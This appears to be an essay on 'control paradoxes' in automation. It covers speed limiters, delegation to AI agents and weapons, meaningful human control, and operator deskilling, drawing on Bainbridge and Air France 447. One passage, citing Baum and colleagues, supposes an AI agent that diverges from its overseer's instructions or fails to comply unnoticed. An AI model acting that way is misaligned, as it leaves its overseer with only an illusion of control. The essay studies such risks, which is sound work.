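Many devices improve control over *X* in some circumstances and weaken it in others. Santoni de Sio and Fossa mention a speed control system that the driver can't override even in an emergency. Suppose a driver installs such a system to get better control over her car's speed. Most of her journeys are routine, but on a few there is an emergency and she suddenly needs a different speed, perhaps because a lorry is coming up fast behind her.

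Suppose that without the system, she has control over her speed on 95% of routine journeys and in 60% of emergencies, and that with it, she has control in 99.9% and 20% of these cases. Both changes happen because she can't interfere with the system: her speed can't creep up on a quiet road, but she also can't accelerate away from the lorry.

Let *e* be the share of journeys that are emergencies, and suppose that the system doesn't change it. Her overall rate of control is then:

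- without the system, 0.95(1 − *e*) + 0.60*e* = 0.95 − 0.35*e*
- with the system, 0.999(1 − *e*) + 0.20*e* = 0.999 − 0.799*e*

The two rates are equal when *e* = 0.049/0.449, or about 10.9%. If emergencies make up less than that share of her journeys, the system raises her overall rate of control. If they make up 1%, that rate rises from 94.65% to 99.10%.

This looks like a great improvement, but it treats all losses of control as equally bad. Going slightly too fast on an empty road usually does little harm, whereas being stuck at the wrong speed in front of a lorry can kill. Suppose that losing control in an emergency does 100 times as much harm, on average, as losing it on a routine journey. The results for 10,000 journeys, 100 of them emergencies, are:

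| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Routine journeys on which she loses control | 495 | about 10 |
| Emergencies in which she loses control | 40 | 80 |
| All journeys on which she loses control | 535 | about 90 |
| Total harm, counting one routine loss as 1 | 4,495 | about 8,010 |

Expected harm per journey therefore rises from about 0.45 to 0.80, even though she loses control on far fewer journeys. The system prevents about 485 routine losses and adds 40 in emergencies, so it does more harm than good if an emergency loss is more than about 12 times as bad as a routine one. If it were only 5 times as bad, she would be better off with the system.

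Whether this is a control paradox depends on what she would count as losing control of her speed. The condition *r*(*T*) > *r*(0) compares only the chances of losing control, not how much harm follows. If every drift above the speed limit counts, the system makes her less likely to lose control. If only a failure to get the speed she needs in an emergency counts, the system doubles her risk from 4 in 1,000 journeys to 8 in 1,000. The second definition seems more useful for someone who wanted control of her speed mainly to avoid being hurt. It is misleading to tell her only that the system gives her control 99.10% of the time.

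The calculation changes if the system also makes emergencies rarer, as it might if a steady speed gave her fewer unpleasant surprises. If it halved them, from 100 in 10,000 journeys to 50, she would lose control in 80% of those, or 40, the same number as before. She would still have the benefit on routine journeys, so expected harm would fall to about 0.40. The system would break even with a slightly smaller reduction, to about 56 emergencies in 10,000 journeys, because the routine benefit would offset some additional emergency losses.

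These figures assume that she can still handle one in five of the remaining emergencies, but the system might prevent the easy ones. With the system installed, she would have kept control in 20 of the original 100 emergencies. If those 20 were among the 50 that no longer happen, she would lose control in all 50 that remain, and expected harm would be about 0.50, which is still worse than having no system. Judging such a device requires knowing which emergencies it prevents as well as how many.

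### Is every control paradox a trade-off described coarsely?

One might object that the driver has simply exchanged control over her speed in emergencies for control over her speed on routine journeys. If these are two different things to control, this is a trade-off, and it looks paradoxical only when someone lumps both together as "her speed". The same objection applies to any control paradox, since the device always helps in some circumstances and does harm in others.

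The London Review of Books' *Why Things Bite Back*, another review of Tenner's book, raises this difficulty for revenge effects. The reviewer argues that whether something is a revenge effect or a side effect depends on how one frames the process, especially what one takes the main intention to be. Tenner thought that better equipment and sports medicine had made sport more boring, but this is a revenge effect only if people introduced them to make sport more interesting. Television coverage of daring skiing can also make the skiing look easy. The reviewer counts this as a definite revenge effect, but finds that it "vanishes" once one breaks it into stages. The camera angle makes the slope look flatter, and the wish to film something thrilling did not dictate that angle.

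Sunstein notes that jeopardy can also start to look like perversity if a reform's goals are described abstractly enough. A policy that gets people to eat fewer calories may leave them thinner but sadder. It has worked if the goal was to reduce calories, but it is perverse if the goal was to improve their lives. Any control paradox can therefore be redescribed as a trade-off by stating the goals more precisely, and almost any bad trade-off can be called a paradox if its goals are stated vaguely enough.

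The best reply is that what the controller wanted settles the description, at least roughly. The driver wanted her speed under control overall, whatever journeys she made. She did not want routine control and emergency control as separate goods, any more than someone who buys a roof wants separate protection from drizzle and from storms. If the system leaves her with less control overall, she has less of what she installed it to get. By contrast, someone who gives up money or pleasure for better control may get everything they wanted from the device and still think they gave up too much.

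This also answers the point about stages. At each moment the system measures the car's speed and adjusts the engine, as its designers intended. The conflict is still real, even though it becomes visible only when one compares the results over all of the driver's journeys with what she wanted.

The objector can still say that the reply depends on weights. To conclude that the driver is worse off overall, somebody has to decide how many routine losses are as bad as one emergency loss, and this looks rather like weighing one good against another. This is partly true. Two drivers who put the ratio at 5 and at 100 will disagree about the system, and they may go on disagreeing when they have all the facts about how it works. However, both kinds of loss matter to them largely because somebody may get hurt, so they can compare the two by counting injuries. They have no similar way to compare injuries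 with the pleasure of driving. Hirschman makes a related observation about politics. He thinks that arguments about a reform's drawbacks persuade fewer people than claims of perversity, because judging the drawbacks requires a difficult and subjective comparison of very different things.

The reply fails when the controller never wanted *X* controlled overall. For example, a delivery firm might install speed controllers only to stop its drivers from getting speeding fines. The firm would then have got what it wanted, while making its drivers less safe in emergencies. This is a trade-off between two different goods, though perhaps a disgraceful one.

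The reply is also weak when there is no single aim. If a town council makes speed controllers compulsory, some members may have voted for quieter streets and others for fewer deaths, and the council as a whole may not have wanted either. The reply fails when a critic supplies the aim afterwards, for example by insisting that every device is meant to make life better. When the aim is unclear, it may help to ask what the controller, before buying the device, would have counted as a failure of the device. The driver would surely have included an emergency in which the system stopped her from getting away, but the delivery firm might not have thought about it.

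### What follows for choice

A trade-off may be worth accepting. People who can't drive may care little about giving up control of the pedals if they can visit their friends without asking anyone for a lift. Knowing how the device works isn't enough to make the choice, because people also have to decide how much they value each good, and they can reasonably differ.

People may also have to decide together. If each buyer of an automated car could choose whom it should endanger in an unavoidable crash, their combined choices might put cyclists or elderly people at greater risk. Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that a parliament or public agency may be better placed to make such decisions, since it can also represent people outside the car.

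A control paradox defeats the reason for adopting the device. The driver wanted better control over her speed, but she has less of it where it matters most to her. She might keep the system for another reason, such as a lower insurance premium, but she would then be accepting worse control to save money, and she should ask whether she would have bought it on those terms.

A higher risk of losing control doesn't always defeat the whole reason for adopting a technology, though. If the office manager's building houses a laboratory, a drift of two degrees might ruin an experiment, while a day without heating would only mean that everyone goes home. Her central system would still give her the precision she mainly wanted.

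Changing a device that presents a control paradox is often better than arguing about whether to accept it. If the driver's system had an override, she would sometimes use it when she shouldn't, so her control on routine journeys might fall from 99.9% to 99%, but in emergencies it might return to 60%. With emergencies at 1% of journeys and the same weights as before, expected harm would be about 0.41 per journey, compared with 0.80 with the original system and 0.45 with none. Or she could use the original system only on roads where emergencies are very rare. With these numbers, it reduces expected harm, compared with no system, when fewer than about 1 journey in 800 is an emergency.

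Better design can also make a trade-off less severe. Santoni de Sio and Fossa hope that new forms of cooperation between people and driving systems will preserve more of both kinds of autonomy. If a person still has to give up some of one good to get another, doing so can make sense. But giving up control over *X* solely to gain more control over *X* makes sense only if some parts of that control matter more than others.

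### "Paradox" in organisation theory

People who study organisations use the word "paradox" in a different sense. In *Juggling Paradoxical Goals*, Gotsi, Andriopoulos and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition of paradoxes as "persistent contradictions between interdependent elements". For example, a company's research laboratory has to explore ideas that may lead to radical inventions, but also help the company make money in the short term. If managers can find the best balance between these goals, they can treat the conflict as a trade-off and solve it by optimisation. They face a paradox when no optimum is available and the tension keeps coming back.

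Organisation theorists also contrast paradoxes with trade-offs, but they ask whether there is a best answer. The test for a control paradox is whether the loss of control affects the thing that somebody wanted to control. The driver's speed controller may present a control paradox, but it is hardly a paradox in the organisational sense, because an override would largely solve it. The tension between making one's own driving decisions and being free to get about is a trade-off under the control test, but organisation theorists might well count it as a paradox.

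The difference affects what people should do. *Understanding pragmatic paradoxes* (Cunha, Rego and colleagues, 2023) says that managers can learn to be comfortable with many lasting tensions and even use them as a source of new ideas. This would be bad advice for somebody whose speed controller doubles her losses of control in emergencies. The paper makes an exception for pragmatic paradoxes, which are contradictory demands that employees have no power to negotiate, such as an order to act spontaneously. An employee who obeys that order is not acting spontaneously, so she has also disobeyed it. Control paradoxes are different because they involve no contradiction.

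Some of the cases in this literature may also be control paradoxes. Gotsi and colleagues studied the research laboratory of a large American technology company, which for more than three decades concentrated too much either on learning or on commercial performance. Senior managers tried to redirect attention to the neglected goal, but this could backfire and add to the imbalance. Cunha and colleagues mention the classic example of an organisation that introduces formal rules to control its employees' behaviour, finds that the rules lead to disobedience, and responds with more rules. The organisation loses control of the same behaviour it wanted to control. To establish a control paradox, one would still have to show that the rules improved some of the employees' conduct, and that the organisation was more likely to lose control of its employees with the rules than without them.

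## Does delegating control mean losing it?

A driver who can't override her speed controller may lose control in an emergency. Di Nucci argued in *Are drones out of control?*, a 2016 guest post on the GAEI website, that she hasn't already given up control by letting a machine set her speed, though many people would say she has.

### The argument about drones

Armed drones keep soldiers out of danger and may kill fewer bystanders than other weapons. Yet in 2016 they were so unpopular that the columnist Simon Jenkins welcomed the prospect of a Trump presidency because it would at least end drone strikes. Di Nucci thought that much of this fear rested on a bad argument, which goes roughly like this: drones have such obvious benefits that people will give them more and more tasks, until nobody controls decisions about life and death. One could doubt that people would slide so far. Di Nucci instead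 rejects the assumption that each task they hand over costs them some control. He makes three claims:

1. Delegating control does not normally mean losing it or having less of it.
2. Delegating control normally increases it.
3. Both claims hold whether the delegate is a person or a system.

His reasoning can be set out in steps:

- Someone can have control over a thing without steering it from moment to moment.
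- People normally delegate a task to somebody or something better placed to do it.
- Whoever delegates the task keeps control of the whole, because delegating is itself a way of exercising control.
- The task therefore goes better and still goes as the delegator wants, so she has more control over it than before.
- None of this depends on the delegate being human.

His everyday example is his bicycle, which he has locked in the courtyard outside his office instead of watching it or dragging it indoors. He thinks this gives him more control over it, because the lock secures it better than he could and he can spend the day on something else.

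Di Nucci also compares delegating control to choosing not to choose. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, notes that many people would rather not pick their own health or retirement plan, and may pay an institution they trust to do it for them. They have still made a choice, and Di Nucci thinks that someone who delegates direct control likewise still has control. Sunstein adds that insisting that people choose for themselves can be paternalistic. A rule that makes a driver keep her hands on the wheel for the sake of her own control could be called paternalistic too.

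If Di Nucci is right, many supposed control paradoxes are only losses of direct control. A driver who switches to an automatic gearbox no longer decides when to change gear. But she wanted to control the car's speed, and she still does that as well as before. A critic would have to show that she is now more likely to end up at a speed she doesn't want.

However, "normally" allows exceptions, and a control paradox would be one. Unless the argument's premises are true of a particular device, it doesn't show that people keep control when they delegate to that device.

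### Is the delegate better, and does the delegator keep control?

People don't always delegate to someone more competent. Sunstein argues that whether to choose or delegate depends largely on the burden of making the decision and the harm from errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman spends 20 hours picking her own pension fund and ends up €300 worse off than with the best fund. An adviser's standard choice would leave her €500 worse off but take none of her time. If she values her time at more than €10 an hour, she should delegate, even though the adviser is worse at the task and her pension will be further from what she wants.

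The bicycle lock may be a similar case. It certainly gives Di Nucci more control than leaving the bicycle unguarded, which is the realistic alternative when he has to work. It's less clear that the lock gives him more control than guarding the bicycle himself, because a thief with the right tools can cut through a lock, and an owner beside the bicycle would at least notice. The lock clearly saves him time, since he can work instead of watching the bicycle.

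The step about keeping control of the whole is weaker. A person exercises control when she delegates, but she may not keep it. Someone who puts her savings into an irrevocable trust does so freely but has no control over the money afterwards. Di Nucci still controls his bicycle in the afternoon because he has the key. If he lost the key, the lock would still hold the bicycle, but he couldn't ride it home.

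Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio were more careful about this in 2014, when they made it a condition that people keep overall control of whatever they delegate to. They also named two situations in which direct, conscious control is preferable:

- People have reason to think that the scripts guiding their automatic behaviour may conflict with their general goals.
- They have reason to fear that somebody else could take control of that behaviour and direct it against their interests.

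Both conditions are about human habits, and the chapter extends them to robots only "with due caution". A person driving to the airport may turn off towards the office out of habit. Similarly, a navigation system that always picks the fastest route may send a nervous driver over a mountain pass. The danger from outsiders is easier to picture with machines, since a stranger could break into a car's software.

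The chapter also answers people who think they can trust their own bodies in a way they can't trust machines. In some psychology experiments, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, without realising that anything had influenced them. Such results are disputed, so Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio claim only that, if the results hold, outsiders can direct a person's automatic behaviour too. This suggests that neither bodies nor machines are safe delegates in principle, but it doesn't show that they are equally safe.

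Either risk can produce a control paradox, because the same feature can create both the risk and the benefit. A machine that works without its owner's input saves her effort, but it also keeps working when its instructions don't suit the situation or when a stranger has changed them.

### Does a lock resemble a system that selects its own actions?

A lock only has to stay shut, and its owner knows exactly what it will do. By contrast, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to a target description. With many other drones, a remote operator may still make every decision about targets and force. Di Nucci's post doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. His argument holds up fairly well for remotely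 operated drones, because their pilots still control them. For a weapon that selects its own targets, somebody has to show that it will select the ones its users want, and the lock example doesn't show this.

It may also matter whether the delegate is a person. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research group leader who gives her correspondence to an AI agent. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. A human secretary would learn from training and from working in the group why unpublished results must stay confidential. The leader could ask him whether he understood why, and correct him if he didn't. Baum and colleagues argue that she can't rely on any of these methods with an AI agent. Nor can she check every message instead, because she would be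 redoing much of the work.

Delegating to people also carries risks. Economists who study delegation usually assume that the delegate's interests differ from the delegator's and that incentives are needed to align them. Baum and colleagues don't think an AI agent has rival interests, but its dispositions may still diverge from what the leader has asked for. So it seems wrong to say that delegating to a system is always riskier than delegating to a person, though the leader needs different precautions.

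Di Nucci had reservations about drones too, but he thought these reservations had nothing to do with control. The Obama administration estimated that American strikes in places such as Pakistan killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians from 2009 to 2015. These figures include strikes by manned aircraft, and other estimates of civilian deaths go up to 800. Di Nucci assumed that many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones, because sending troops would have been much harder politically.

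Whether this is a problem of control depends on what is being controlled. If drones make killing politically easier, citizens who want their government to use force only rarely may have less control over how often it does so, even if pilots control each strike precisely.

### Off switches and other ways to reverse a delegation

The members of a university department can control their corridor lights without an off switch, because they can vote at a meeting to replace the system. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio don't apply this reasoning to weapons. In their view, a political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones may be responsible for what the drones do, but she no longer controls them if nobody can shut them down. They accept that the criteria for control may depend on the context.

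Time probably explains much of the difference between lights and drones. The power to reverse a delegation preserves control only if the owner can notice the system's first unwanted action and stop the system before it causes unacceptable harm. If the corridor lights start staying on all night, the department may take a month to notice and hold a meeting, but the delay will waste only a little electricity. A drone that has selected the wrong house may leave its owner only two minutes to notice and stop it.

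On this view, an off switch is just a very fast decision procedure. It is useless if nobody is watching, and sometimes switching off is dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, rejects the requirement even for weapons. Soldiers can't call back an artillery shell, but few people conclude that they have no control over artillery. Wood thinks control can come from limits that people set beforehand, such as where and when a weapon operates, how long it runs before it deactivates itself, and which sensors have to agree before it attacks. If an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from tractors, a commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. To have control, she has to understand the weapon well enough to choose such limits,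 not merely launch it.

Limits like these preserve some control, because they restrict what can go wrong when nobody can intervene. But Wood defends a rather weak kind of control. On his account, a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is using it criminally, although he doesn't control where the bullets land. People who worry about weapons mostly want control over who gets hurt. The man doesn't have that control, and the commander has it only as far as her precautions keep tractors out of the way.

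Baum and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents. Before the agent starts, the research leader writes down rules, values and limits, and when it must refer a matter to her. For example, she might require it to pass on anything from a journalist. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. This can fail if she leaves something out, the system implements a rule badly, or the agent doesn't comply, and she can miss the failure when she inspects the agent's work. Baum and colleagues recognise that the arrangement could give her only an illusion of control.

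### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. The principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The phrase became popular before anyone had worked out in detail what the principle required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

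They point out that it isn't enough for a person to be "in the loop". An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision, but she may have too little information to make any of them differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions instead:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
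- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

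The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A weapon's sensors track whether children are near a target if, across a wide range of situations, they would detect children when some were there and would not report any when there were none. A run of correct results doesn't establish that a system is tracking what it is meant to track. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

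*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes this "world-tracking" from "reason-tracking", which means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible. A weapon could identify every vehicle correctly and still attack after its commander had accepted a surrender.

Drunk driving illustrates tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility goes back to his decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the tracing condition to help prevent accidents as well as identify who is to blame. A person who knows what a system can't do, and expects to answer for it, has both the knowledge and the motive to prevent an accident.

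Meaningful human control differs from the control at stake in a control paradox, because the reasons a system must respond to need not be its owner's. A car that prevents its owner from speeding may be under meaningful human control through the legislators who set the speed limit, even though the owner has less control over her speed than she wanted. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that both of its conditions are met when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack.

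### The two conditions in an automated car

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) apply the theory to cars that can drive themselves but sometimes hand control back to a driver. Under Michon's scheme, someone who only chooses the destination already has strategic control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that the scheme would count people as in control while they are "holding very loose reins".

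To satisfy the tracking condition, the car has to respond to more than the destination. Some relevant reasons are proximal, or close to a particular action, such as the need to brake now for a pedestrian. Others are distal, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly, or society's traffic rules. Baum and colleagues emphasise that a car may respond perfectly to the proximal reasons and still fail on the distal ones. For example, it could brake, merge and give way correctly while driving as if its owner were in a hurry.

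Engineers don't always have to change the car to improve tracking. If automated cars can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give the cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists.

Tracing can fail when nobody has both the relevant knowledge and a sense of responsibility. A manufacturer may know the limits of its driving system but pass all responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions. The driver may accept that responsibility but badly overestimate the car, or her own ability to take over in time.

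In 2018 an automated car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a test driver inside. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that people have considered blaming the test driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators who allowed the car on the road. Naming the test driver as responsible would not be enough to satisfy the tracing condition, which also requires that she had suitable training and a practical chance to prevent the crash.

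Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think less human driving could come with more human control if the car responds well to the plans of drivers, designers and policymakers. This resembles Di Nucci's claim that delegation increases control. But this gain depends on how well people design the car and the roads, and some of the added control may belong to people outside the car.

### Criticism and refinements since 2025

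Wood objects that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. Suppose his office thermostat learns how warm he feels and adjusts the temperature to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. The thermostat didn't respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood thinks he still had control of it and merely forgot about his colleague.

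This seems right if Wood could have turned the heating up when his colleague arrived, and a defender of tracking could then reply that the system includes Wood himself. Wood goes further and claims that he would have control even if he could change the setting only in the early morning. That is harder to accept. He could have planned for the visit, but by the afternoon he could no longer keep the room as he wants it if something unexpected happened.

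The reasons may also not settle what a system should do, which Kozlovski argues causes problems for both tracking and tracing. If one route home is quicker and another is more pleasant, and neither is better overall, a car that responds perfectly to its owner's reasons still has to take one of them. Something else must determine the choice, perhaps a default that an engineer chose years earlier. This hardly matters for one trip, but it could matter a great deal for a program that recommends whom to hire.

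In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) doubts that designers could ever know all the relevant reasons in advance, and recommends giving people ways to contest what a system does. Kuilman also argues that knowledge and causal influence aren't enough to establish who is responsible, because they can't account for problems that nobody knew to look for. Tracing responsibility therefore also requires norms about who ought to answer for what.

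Like Collingridge, Kuilman warns that technology in wide use becomes hard to change, and this matters more for delegation. A department can vote to remove its corridor lights, but a country that wanted to live without cars would have to rebuild much of itself. It could still reverse the decision in principle, but *d* may have grown from a month to several decades.

Other researchers are trying to make the conditions measurable. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model that scores how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car can exert over it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' behaviour with how much control they reported feeling. Such comparisons are useful because drivers can feel in control when they are not.

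A person can also keep final approval and still lose control. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. Software that recommends targets can't attack anything by itself, but Wood thinks analysts who routinely approve whatever it recommends have less control than a commander who carefully plans an autonomous attack and then can't intervene. This is a good reason to distrust a human's place in the process as a measure of control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) likewise urges the US Defense Department to assess AI by how far people retain control over the process instead of whether a human is in or on the loop.

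The law on weapons may eventually depend on these definitions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch has argued that people should control each individual attack. Wood says this standard would also rule out anti-missile systems that have to react without waiting for anyone. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not agree that it should be binding.

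### When delegation keeps control

Whether a delegator keeps control depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance, in a given period, that the task goes seriously against her wishes, whether through a mistake, instructions that don't fit her goals or an outsider's interference. Let *q* be the chance that she then fails to correct it in time. Her risk of losing control is *p* × *q*. Di Nucci's argument is mainly about *p*, which a more competent delegate should reduce. But delegating can raise *q*, because she sees less of what is going on and has fewer chances to intervene.

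Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the research leader makes a serious mistake in 2% of weeks when she answers her own mail, such as sending confidential results to the wrong person. She corrects half of these mistakes before they do harm, so she loses control in 1% of weeks. Her AI agent makes a serious mistake in only 1.5% of weeks, but she reads few of its messages and corrects one mistake in ten. She now loses control in 1.35% of weeks, so she has less control over her correspondence than before, even though the agent makes fewer serious mistakes than she did.

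With these figures, delegating would improve her control only if the agent made serious mistakes in fewer than about 1.1% of weeks, compared with her own 2%. She could also improve *q*. If the agent held sensitive replies for a day and she reviewed them during that time, she might again correct half of the mistakes. Her risk would then fall to 0.75%, but replies would be slower.

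## How operators lose skill, attention and the chance to act

People who delegate a task to a device often stay on as its operators, ready to correct the device or take over. Their ability to do this largely determines *q*, the chance that they fail to correct a serious mistake in time. Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes this job harder in several ways. Her main examples are industrial plants, but the argument also applies to aircraft and, perhaps, to medicine.

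### From doing to watching

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and with monitoring the automated system.

Operators get out of practice when a machine does the controlling for them. A skilled operator can change a plant's temperature smoothly with a few adjustments. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the temperature swing around the target. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again. She has to wait to see what each adjustment does, and if the reading looks odd, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the adjustment.

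An operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also acquire much of this knowledge only by running the plant and seeing what happens. In 1983, Bainbridge mentioned an existing worry that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never have had those skills.

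Even a perfectly practiced operator has to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic device doesn't have that time.

Experiments on vigilance suggest that even highly motivated people can't monitor a device effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so watching it may not keep an operator informed. An alarm can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

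Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If its owners installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it. At best, she can judge whether the results look acceptable. It's also unclear why her judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer if it wasn't good enough to run the plant.

Eventually something happens that the device can't manage, and control of the plant returns to the operator. These situations tend to need more skill than usual, but the operator is now less skilled than before. The device may also have been compensating for a growing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

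To correct a failure, an operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong and take the right action in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator who runs the plant by hand has a 95% chance of completing each step if she completed the one before. She then corrects about 86% of failures. If each chance drops to 80% after she has spent some years watching a device run the plant, she corrects only 51%. The share she fails to correct rises from 14% to 49%, so the device must make failures about 3.4 times rarer to keep her risk of losing control the same.

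Bainbridge calls it a paradox that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. Her argument explains why operators take over badly, but it doesn't establish a control paradox, because she doesn't compare how often people lose control of plants with and without automation. If operators very rarely have to take over, they may still have better control than before.

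### What airline pilots retain

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which does most of the navigation.

The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. They flew several phases of a flight, first with the autopilot and then with less and less help. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, and from 7 of 48 without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying with all these aids off.

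Partial automation caused more speed errors during the missed approach, a busy phase in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Pilots who steered by hand but left the automatic throttle on strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds. When they controlled the throttle themselves and flew without the flight director, they strayed from only 2 of 32.

The pilots did worse on tasks that required more thinking. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and keep track of where they were and what came next. All but one could still fly to a beacon. But seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

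Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that normally report instrument faults, then introduced faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Five of the 12 hadn't compared it with the other altimeters, which were working. When every speed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until they set off the warning for a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times.

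About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. That figure is very uncertain in a sample of 16, and it doesn't show that inattention had eroded their skills, because less conscientious pilots may both let their minds wander and make more errors.

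A larger weakness is that Casner and colleagues had no comparison group, such as similar pilots who had flown without automation or the same pilots earlier in their careers. Their results therefore show which skills were weak, but not how much automation had weakened them. The results do agree with an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in 1971, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

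### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

Shortly after 2 a.m., the captain left the cockpit to rest and two copilots took over. The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the loss of control took less than two minutes:

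- **2:10:05.** The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. One copilot took the controls and raised the nose. The speed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60.
- **2:10:16.** The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed.
- **2:10:36.** The left-hand speed display became correct again, after being wrong for 29 seconds.
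- **2:10:51.** The stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. The copilot at the controls applied full power and kept raising the nose, although ending a stall requires lowering it.
- **2:11:42.** The captain returned. The aircraft was by then falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

The recordings stopped at 2:14:28. According to the BEA, the crew never understood that they were stalling.

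The situation they took over was not especially demanding. Without the autopilot, the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight with hardly any up or down movement of the controls, though the pilot had to keep the wings level in turbulence. But the disconnection surprised the copilots, and neither had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. Airline pilots almost never fly by hand at that height, so they don't learn to do it on the job either. The copilots lacked this skill more because they had never learned it than because they had forgotten it, like the later generations of operators in Bainbridge's argument.

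The aircraft's design contributed to the crash, as did the crew's lack of practice. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the readings it relied on as invalid. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. This was a design fault, though a better-trained crew might have ignored the misleading warning.

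Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings, but had stayed close to their flight path. Airlines and regulators concluded from these incidents that the risk was under control. The accident shows that Bainbridge's mechanism can kill people, but not how often it does so or whether more people would die if pilots flew whole journeys by hand.

### Air defence and the lack of time

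The Air France copilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. Soldiers who operate air defence systems may have about as long to decide whether to shoot something down.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that humans often have little real control over air defence systems, which detect and classify approaching aircraft and missiles and can fire at them under human supervision. The systems work too fast for operators to deliberate and are too complex for them to understand why something has been classified as a threat. Operators must also keep watch for long periods when nothing happens, then make a decision that may be impossible to make well.

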